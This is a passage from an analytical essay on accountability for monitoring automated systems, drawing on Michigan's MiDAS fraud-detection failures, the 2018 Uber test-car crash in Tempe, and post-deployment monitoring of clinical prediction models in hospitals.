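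| Fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: automated findings | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Final review: findings by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review: findings that the computer started and an investigator handled | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure therefore applies to 22,427 of roughly 53,600 cases. The final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and the agency reversed about 70% of them overall. The agency's categories seem to have changed between the two reviews, so the figures do not match exactly. The 85% figure is probably the better estimate for findings by the computer alone, because it covers more of those findings.

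A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to income spreading. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Some of these reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than innocence. Still, an honest mistake did not justify the large penalties, which depended on fraud.

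A federal appeals court relied on the 93% figure in 2019 and attributed it to Michigan's Auditor General. The claimants had taken the number from news articles, and their lawyer conceded later that year that the state had never produced the auditor's report they had cited, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The Auditor General did publish a similar figure in February 2016, reporting that only 8% of appealed claims had involved fraud, according to Bridge Michigan.

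The 44% reversal rate suggests that human review worked poorly. An investigator who applies the same rule as the automated system to the same unanswered questionnaire will reach the same wrong result. The agency may also have sent investigators a different kind of case, so the gap between 44% and 85% does not measure how much they reduced errors.

### Notices that nobody read

People had several innocent reasons for not answering. The agency often wrote to them long after they had stopped claiming benefits and no longer expected to hear from it. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. Nearly a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent an email telling her to check the account. She did not respond, and in May 2015 MiDAS issued notices charging her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters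 in her account unread because she was no longer seeking benefits.

The agency sent Mendyk's questionnaires to an address she had left. The post office returned several of its letters between December 2014 and October 2016. Meanwhile, the agency took nearly $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. Michelle Davison's first notice came back as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency a new address by telephone the next month, but it never resent the questionnaire, and in January it issued another fraud finding.

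The claimants were partly at fault, since they had a duty to keep their addresses current, and the records suggest that some of them, or someone in their household, did open their accounts. But the agency had the returned envelopes, which were good evidence that the claimants' failure to reply was not evidence of fraud.

Penalty revenue was also a misleading measure of the system's performance. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. MiDAS started only in late 2013, so it may not account for all of the growth. Wrongly collected penalties add to such a fund just as valid ones do, so a manager who judged the system by its revenue would have thought it was a success. The legislature took $10 million from the fund in December 2016 to help balance the budget, and a later budget used $68 million,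 according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M*.

### The people accused as monitors

Appeals were the main way to discover errors while the system was running. The people accused had a strong reason to check the findings against them, and they knew facts about their own work that MiDAS did not have. In effect, they monitored the system, although nobody had assigned them that job and each could see only their own case.

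People accused of fraud were badly placed to challenge the decisions. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected them, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. People never appealed 62,784 of the fraud cases from this period, and appeals resolved only 4,955, about one in fourteen of the combined total.

The same failure could cause a false fraud finding and prevent a complaint about it. Someone who had moved did not receive the questionnaire, so MiDAS recorded fraud. They did not receive the notice either, so they did not appeal. An organisation that relies on complaints will therefore hear least from the people it has failed to reach. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness, because they all depended on the gauge that stuck.

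Complaints could reach staff who were unable to act on them. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments. When people called with questions about a finding or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. She had no power to stop collection, and testified that she learned of the problems with MiDAS only in 2017. The bankruptcy unit sent files to the state's lawyers so they could oppose cancelling people's debts, but it had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

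Even this weak monitoring eventually produced strong evidence of a problem. The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That summer, the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from the judges so its own staff could review them first. By late September, staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, or 8%, FOX 17 reported.

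People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so appeals could have made MiDAS look worse than it was. The exaggeration was small, since the agency later reversed 85% of the computer's unappealed findings. A tally of appeal results during 2014 would probably have come close to showing how often MiDAS was wrong. But a judge who overturns a finding corrects one person's record without changing the logic tree. The court opinions don't describe anyone whose job was to report appeal results to the people who maintained the rules.

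### The agency and its contractors

The agency hired CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, to help plan the system and then run the project office. FAST Enterprises adapted its commercial software to build MiDAS. The agency supplied the logic trees and kept the final say over policies and forms.

All three did some checking. CSG tracked the schedule, the budget, and whether MiDAS did what the agency had requested. After the launch, FAST's job was to make sure the system continued to "do what it's expected to do". Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, received updates at least every two weeks. She testified that there was a hiccup here or there, "but it did what we thought it was to do."

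They may well have been right. MiDAS seems to have followed its rules, and these checks tested whether it did. Checking whether the people it accused had committed fraud is a separate task, and the duties described in the court opinions do not clearly include it. CSG did have to monitor the system's performance, and the District Court thought this monitoring should have alerted CSG to the faulty findings. But "performance" could mean speed and cost as easily as accuracy.

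Responsibility for legal compliance was just as scattered. FAST had agreed that its letter templates would meet federal and state delivery requirements, while CSG's chief executive said compliance was for the state to decide. Within the agency, forms went from the drafting team to the legal department, then to Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy unit, and finally to the director. Geskey said he had not personally reviewed whether certain forms were legally sufficient, or whether income spreading was lawful. The head of the drafting team could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave people due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their property. Because so many people approved the forms, each could reasonably think someone else had checked whether they met that requirement.

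CSG recommended income spreading when neither the employer nor the claimant provided usable figures, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. It also recommended a clearer questionnaire and wanted an examiner to review the decisions MiDAS proposed. The agency adopted income spreading, but its new questionnaire told people less than the old one had. CSG had weakened its own advice on human review by helping to write a request for proposals that required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

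### What the courts decided

In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a settlement in an earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood* (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The state agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them.

Cahoo and the others sought damages, including from the contractors, who argued that the agency had made all the decisions. In 2021 the District Court ruled that a jury could find from the evidence that both companies had helped cause the violations. It considered FAST's argument the stronger of the two, since FAST may have had little control over the agency's policies, but it rejected the defence that FAST had only followed instructions. The ruling let the claims continue without deciding whether either company was liable. The claims were still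 pending in 2023.

The District Court dismissed the claims against three managers, including Singleton, and in June 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to two other officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). By then the case concerned only four people, all of whom had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings and had been sent notices before the state took any money. The appeals court held that no earlier case had clearly prohibited treating them this way, and it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The ruling therefore does little to clarify who should have been checking MiDAS.

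In a state class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sued the agency itself. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Whether the agency failed to look or preferred not to

Nobody may have had the job of measuring errors. The agency may also have known about the errors and had reasons not to investigate them, since its fraud findings brought in money and a review would mean giving some of it back.

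The agency had warnings about its rules and forms. Geskey testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the logic trees for fraud, to no effect, although the District Court could not tell whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey testified that the agency knew by 2013 or 2014 that its forms might be deficient. But a manager could have known of these warnings without knowing that most of the rules' results were wrong.

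The court describes one inquiry into the results themselves. Clayton Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, said that he and Geskey had investigated an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and "did not find that to be the case". The agency's final review found that most of the reversed cases were overpayments without intent to defraud, so the two men must have looked too early or not closely enough. Their inquiry suggests that the agency was not deliberately avoiding the question, but it would have had a better answer if it had put somebody in charge of error rates.

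Some direct evidence also suggests that officials did not deliberately avoid looking for errors. Moffett-Massey shut off the automated findings in August 2015 after employees told her that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. The earliest Department of Labor letter in the court record came the following month. The claimants argued that she had known about the errors and carried on regardless, but the District Court found that the evidence did not support this. The court opinions do not connect the penalty fund with a decision not to check.

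A later error worked against the agency. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, state auditors found that the agency had undercalculated fraud penalties about half the time over 20 months and may have failed to assess another $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming in MiDAS. An agency that overlooked only errors in its favour should have caught this one, although different managers may have been in charge by then.

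The case for reluctance is much stronger after August 2015. By late September, the agency knew that its staff had confirmed only 8% of more than 7,000 contested findings. When the Department of Labor wrote that a computer could not make fraud determinations, the agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations. The governor's office maintained that state law prevented a review of cases more than a year old, but Levin disputed this (Michigan Public, May 2016). The agency did not extend its review to cases with staff involvement until around the start of 2017. Unclear responsibility does not explain this delay, because the people in charge already had the figures.

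For the 22 months before that, the record fits neglect better than concealment. The agency's choice of rules caused the false findings, and no monitor could have prevented the first of them, but a named monitor could have exposed the problem. If someone had picked 40 of the computer's findings at random in early 2014 and checked each with the claimant and the employer, they would have found about 34 to be wrong, assuming an error rate of 85%. The check would have taken a few weeks and required none of the special knowledge that a monitor needed at Buncefield or Knight. The hindsight objection is weak here because the returned letters and the growing backlog were visible at the time.

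It is less certain that the director would have acted on the result, given what happened to Geskey's advice. But Geskey was raising a legal objection to a rule, whereas the employees who persuaded Moffett-Massey to turn off the automated findings had brought her examples of findings that made no sense, so thirty-four more examples would probably have persuaded her sooner.

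## The Uber test car crash in Tempe

Uber had given the person in the driver's seat of its self-driving test cars the job of monitoring the computer's driving, whereas in Michigan nobody clearly had the job of checking the computer's fraud findings. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards where she had put it.

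Most of the evidence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radar, cameras, a laser scanner and its own driving software, which was still in development. On mapped routes the software did all the driving. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. Watching was clearly Vasquez's job, so the crash is a good test of how much an organisation gains by making someone responsible for monitoring.

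### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when Herzberg started across the road from its left.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving | Still looking down |
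| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay | Looked up about a second before impact |
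| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Each time it changed the class, it discarded those positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, so it repeatedly failed to predict her path across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only while it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

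By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had set the limit at about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It had also programmed a one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during that second. If braking within the limit could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software would apply it. Otherwise it would only slow the car gradually, even though braking harder would have softened the impact.

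Uber relied on the operator in these emergencies, but the car did not warn her when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The software had been reclassifying the same object for more than four seconds, a sign that it was misreading the road, but the tablet beside Vasquez showed only the route and the car's movement.

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without the computer's help. Investigators who went there at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit the road well enough, although it looks very dark in the dashboard video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash, whereas Vasquez had about one. On Flight 401, a glance at the altimeter at almost any point in two minutes would have saved the aircraft. Monitoring a car at 44 mph is much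 harder, because the driver has to watch the road nearly all the time.

### What surrounded the operator

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber sent out two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat alongside and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made events easier to record, and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. After the change, operators sometimes had to look away from the road as part of their work.

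The Berlin experiments give some reason to doubt that a second person doubles the checking. But Uber's pairs had different tasks and sat next to each other, and a colleague in the passenger seat would have noticed the driver watching a television show. Losing someone who would notice this was probably worse than losing a second person to watch the road.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an obvious interest in the result,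 but Thatcham Research in Britain also tested a real XC90 with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed down considerably.

Uber had a real technical reason for turning the system off, but its own software braked less hard and in fewer situations. Uber relied on the operator to brake when the software didn't, or didn't brake hard enough. The conflict between the two systems could be solved. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority.

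A camera in each car filmed the operator. Uber said that managers reviewed recordings at random, but it could not document how often, and it admitted that they usually did so only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even with so little checking, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car.

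Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last three months of 2017. Because managers rarely checked the recordings, her clean record is weak evidence of good conduct and does not rule out that she had watched television on earlier shifts.

The operator's duty to monitor the car was clear, but management's responsibilities were much less clear. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager dedicated to the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations managed those risks alongside his or her main job, without experience in safety management. No formal plan set out who should assess which risks. If one person had been responsible for checking whether a single operator could reliably do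 what the software could not, that person might have reviewed the decisions about the second seat, the brakes and the recordings together. Arizona did not check this either, since a company testing with an operator on board needed no approval from the state's transport department.

### Probable cause and the guilty plea

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with Vasquez, who failed to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributes to a poor safety culture. The last factors are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

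If Volvo's simulation is roughly right, automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez watching television. By the counterfactual test, disabling it was then as much a cause of Herzberg's death as the operator's inattention. The evidence therefore does not require ranking Vasquez first among those responsible just because she was the last person who could have acted.

The criminal case concerned only one of these causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

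### Why a lone monitor stops looking

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. In the classic experiment on this, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, and participants had to catch these themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and went up and down for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed.

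In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So, at least in sessions of that length, steady automation made people miss failures only when they also had other tasks. Someone with three tasks will sensibly give less attention to the one that seems to be running well without them.

This makes Vasquez a less typical case than the NTSB suggested. The people in the experiment neglected one assigned task for others, whereas she brought the competing task with her, before she had seen how the software would perform that evening. That looks more like deliberate rule-breaking than a lapse of attention, but the two are hard to separate. A person who has driven the same loop 73 times without disaster has learned that looking down is usually safe, and someone with nothing to do for hours will want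 something to do. Laboratory automation also fails far more often than a test car hits somebody. When later experimenters used more realistic levels of reliability, people monitored the system much less well, and their monitoring declined further as they gained experience with it.

*Human control of AI systems* describes the same tendency with AI, which people trust more the longer it has performed well. According to *Check the box!*, people may also hand part of their sense of responsibility to an automated system, much as they do to a co-worker. If so, a person monitoring a machine alone may still loaf.

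Engineers can't solve this just by improving the automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the effect held at Uber, each improvement in the software would have made the operator slightly less able to step in when it failed.

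About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. An alert when the software first began reclassifying Herzberg might therefore have given her just enough time to respond. But the software probably reclassified harmless objects often, and an operator who heard an alert for each one would soon have started ignoring them.

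### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the human operator protects the technology and the company that built it.

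Some evidence suggests that the public assigns blame this way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about an accident and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, each from 0 to 100. They blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that operators may become scapegoats for technical failures, but also raises the possibility that people can escape punishment by delegating a decision to a machine.

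Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could probably have prevented the crash by doing her job, and she broke a rule Uber had taught her in training, which is quite different from being blamed for something beyond her control. But she had no say in whether the car carried a second person, whether the Volvo braked for pedestrians or whether anybody reviewed the recordings, and she was the only person convicted. An operator who was watching the road but reacted half a second too late would have been a much clearer example, and Uber's design exposed all its operators to that risk.

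### How much of the outcome an operator decides

Douer and Meyer (2018) tried to quantify an operator's influence in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, how much that person actually contributes to what happens. An operator can have a lot of one and little of the other. Sommerville used "causal responsibility" for something closer to role responsibility.

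Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the final action and *Y* is everything the automation has detected, worked out and recommended. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action before *Y* is known, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The model has no other source of noise, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

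Suppose the lender's credit model recommends approving half of all applications and rejecting the rest, and a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer overrides one recommendation in ten, equally often in each direction, half of all applications are still approved, so the uncertainty about the final decision, *H*(*Z*), is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The officer's responsibility is 0.47 divided by 1, or 47%.

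| How often the officer departs from the recommendation | Remaining uncertainty, in bits | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| 1 case in 100 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 case in 10 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 1 case in 2 | 1 | 100% |

The last row shows a limit of the measure, which captures how much an officer influences the decision but not whether that influence is good. An officer who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets the highest responsibility score while adding nothing of value.

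Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system in which a person always makes the final decision on whether to fire. They found that the human share is often low even when the person has major functions, because someone working with a much more accurate machine ought to follow it most of the time. They conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" are misleading if they do not specify how much the human can contribute.

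Managers seem to overlook this. In *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer calculated how much responsibility control-room operators in a dairy factory had for a common fault. The result was zero, because the automation was so much more capable than the operators that they should have just followed its indications. Outside observers such as managers rated the operators' responsibility much higher. The result covers one type of fault in one factory, and the managers may have been rating the operators' duties. Still, a manager who believes that the operator is a strong safeguard is less likely to pay for another one.

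In Tempe, unlike at the dairy, a person looking at the road could see what the software could not classify. The measure also averages influence over many events, which is useful to a designer comparing systems. On average, Vasquez probably had very little influence on where the car went, but she could have saved a life by intervening that evening.

Douer and Meyer describe an older measure of a person's responsibility for a single past event, 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. If an attentive operator would have prevented the crash with nothing else changed, *N* is zero and Vasquez's responsibility is 1. If Volvo's brakes would have prevented it with Vasquez still looking down, the responsibility of whoever disabled them is also 1. These scores do not have to add up to 1, so holding Vasquez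 fully responsible does not reduce Uber's responsibility.

### Checking the monitor

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they expect. He also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give false reassurance and allow governments to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Michigan's fraud findings are a fair example, since the agency later reversed many that an investigator had handled.

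Uber was a private company, but the second criticism applies to it very well. Without an operator there to brake, no one would have put software on a public road that did not brake fully in an emergency. The operator's presence made this design look acceptable, although Uber had little evidence that operators were watching.

One reply to Green is that Uber's oversight was badly designed and that better oversight can work. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes work by Mecacci and de Sio, who divide control over automated driving into three levels. These are roughly the strategic (where and whether to drive), the tactical (manoeuvres) and the operational (steering and braking from moment to moment). Uber had left the safety of its tests to a person at the operational level, where there is least time to act. After the crash it used the other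 levels too. It limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, put a second person back in the car and restricted time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

These are sensible changes, and the chime would almost certainly have interrupted Vasquez long before she reached Herzberg. The NTSB said only that the changes begin to address the problem. Uber's simulation suggested that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but engineers who know the details of a crash can be expected to fix the software for that crash. Green also leaves room for better oversight. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Uber could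 have collected such evidence in 2017 from its recordings, which it rarely watched.

Watching the footage would have taken little time. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor, so watching five minutes of footage per operator would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes a week. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes of her drive. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but a supervisor who saw that pattern would have had good reason to ask about it. This second check is also much easier than the first, because an operator who looks down a third of the time does so in nearly every clip.

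A camera can show that an operator's eyes are on the road, but not whether the operator is paying attention. The students who checked circuit boards after a robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. Supervisors can also ignore automatic reports, as Knight's staff ignored their emails, unless reading them is somebody's job. To find out whether operators are paying attention, a company would have to test them. It could, for instance, stage a harmless hazard on a closed course after an hour of uneventful driving and measure how long they take to brake. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for pedestrians.

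## Clinical AI in hospitals after it goes live

A clinical prediction model is software that estimates a patient's risk of some illness or event. Uber's operator in Tempe could have seen the danger by looking up, but a nurse or doctor using one of these models usually can't tell from one patient whether it still works. To find its error rate, somebody has to compare many predictions with what later happened to the patients. Hospitals have the records to do this, as the lender did for its loans.

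### How a model gets worse without anyone noticing

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month and 100 of them develop sepsis. Its sepsis model alerts staff to 80 of the 100 and also raises 320 false alarms, so one alert in five is correct.

The patients may change, for example when a nearby hospital closes its cancer ward and sends people whose blood counts differ from those in the model's original data. The records may also change. If the laboratory renames a test, the model may receive a blank and treat it as a normal result. Changes in treatment can cause similar errors. If doctors used to order a certain blood test only when they suspected sepsis, the model may treat the order as a warning sign. The order no longer signals sepsis once the hospital gives the test to everybody.

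Suppose one of these changes reduces the cases the model catches from 80 a month to 60, while the false alarms stay at 320. The number of patients it misses doubles, from 20 to 40. But a nurse who receives ten alerts a month goes from an average of 2 correct ones to 1.6, and nobody could notice that from experience. The extra 20 missed patients produce no alerts, so the staff on each ward see them as patients who got worse unexpectedly, as happens in hospitals anyway.

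Hospitals also learn the true outcome late. Staff have to wait at least 30 days to check a prediction that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and the patient may go to a different hospital. With sepsis, somebody often has to read the patient's chart to decide whether it was sepsis and when it began.

A model can look worse because it is working. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the infection never turns into sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists such feedback loops among the problems that can appear after launch, along with drift and loss of calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it rates at 20% risk fall ill, for instance. One precaution is a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about current patients but the people treating them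 don't see the results. This gives a baseline unaffected by the model's predictions, but only for the period before it goes live.

### What each possible monitor can see

| Possible monitor | What they can see | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | How the model works, when it changes, and perhaps how it performs elsewhere | The hospital's outcomes, unless the hospital shares them, and news of local changes in care |
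| Hospital informatics team, which runs the clinical software | Every prediction, the data going into the model, and the recorded outcomes | Clinical knowledge of whether an alert was useful, and often the details of the model |
| Clinical department | Which patients really had the condition, how staff respond to alerts, and changes in treatment | Error rates, unless somebody compiles them |
| Individual clinician | One patient and one alert at a time | The other alerts, and the patients the model missed elsewhere |
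| Regulator | The provider's evidence before sale, and any reports of harm | Everyday performance at a particular hospital |

In the renamed blood test example, the laboratory knows about the new name, the informatics team can see the blanks, and the provider knows how heavily the model relies on that test. Each has part of the explanation, as the depot and its contractors did at Buncefield. The provider could close most of this gap at the start by telling the hospital which inputs matter most, what accuracy to expect, and which patient groups the model handles worst. In return, the hospital would have to send back outcomes and warn the provider of changes to its records.

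People who work with these systems do not agree on who should be responsible. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals generally thought that responsibility had to be shared because no single person or organisation could bear it. Patients thought that the health system or their own clinician should determine whether an algorithm was safe to use. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, participants were unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be held accountable for harm.

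Much of this concerns blame, which Sommerville distinguished from the duty to do a task. Several parties can share the blame for a patient's injury even if one named person was assigned to compile the monthly error rate.

The clinician is the easiest person to blame for a model's errors, but is in the worst position to see how often it makes them. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns organisations against making clinicians accountable without giving them the means to exercise that accountability. A doctor can reasonably answer for how she treated a patient after an alert, but not for the 40 patients a month for whom the model raised no alert.

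### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning came in 2021, when independent researchers tested a sepsis model from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was poor at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and that its risk estimates were badly calibrated. It was also poor at catching cases compared with the care patients were already getting, and it could have generated many alerts. Hospitals had nevertheless adopted it widely. The paper also cites a systematic review that found marked differences in performance between hospitals, so a good result at one is weak evidence about the next.

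Anyone designing a monitoring scheme will probably find the comparison with existing care most useful. If a model catches 60 of 100 septic patients, but doctors have already begun treating 55 of those 60, it has added 5. A monitor who counts only correct alerts will overrate such a model.

The Epic model may have performed badly at the test site from the first day, so this is not clearly a case of decay. A hospital could have found the problem by running the model on its own past records before switching it on. The validation shows that people with access to patient records could detect the poor performance. It can't show why so many hospitals used the model anyway. They may have made nobody responsible for checking it, or given the job to someone who was satisfied with the provider's figures.

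### What the national survey measured

Most hospitals that use predictive models now report checking them. In 2023, the American Hospital Association added questions about predictive models to its survey of US hospitals' information technology. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after implementation. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, gives a fuller breakdown.

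| Evaluation with local data, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The 58% figure counts hospitals that monitor all or most of their predictive models. Adding those that monitor only some or a few brings it to 79%. Both percentages exclude hospitals that use no such models. Because 71% of hospitals used predictive models within their electronic records, roughly 41% of all hospitals used them and monitored all or most of them.

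Respondents could also mean different things by "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that looked at each model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that reviewed its models every week. The question covered evaluation with data from the hospital or its wider health system, so a hospital could count work that the system's headquarters had done.

Very few hospitals seem to have reported monitoring none of their models. It is more worrying that nearly one in five could not say what share of their models anyone monitored, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Some of these hospitals probably had a clinical department that was monitoring the models. But if a model went wrong, the hospital's best-informed IT executive might not know whether anyone was checking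 it. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These hospitals may not know whom to ask when a model starts to behave oddly.

According to Chang and colleagues, the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share evaluating them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. There is no 2023 figure for monitoring because that year's questionnaire did not include it.

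All of these percentages are probably too high. Hospitals described their own conduct, and only about half responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that nonresponding hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how well a hospital is run.

### Several names for one duty

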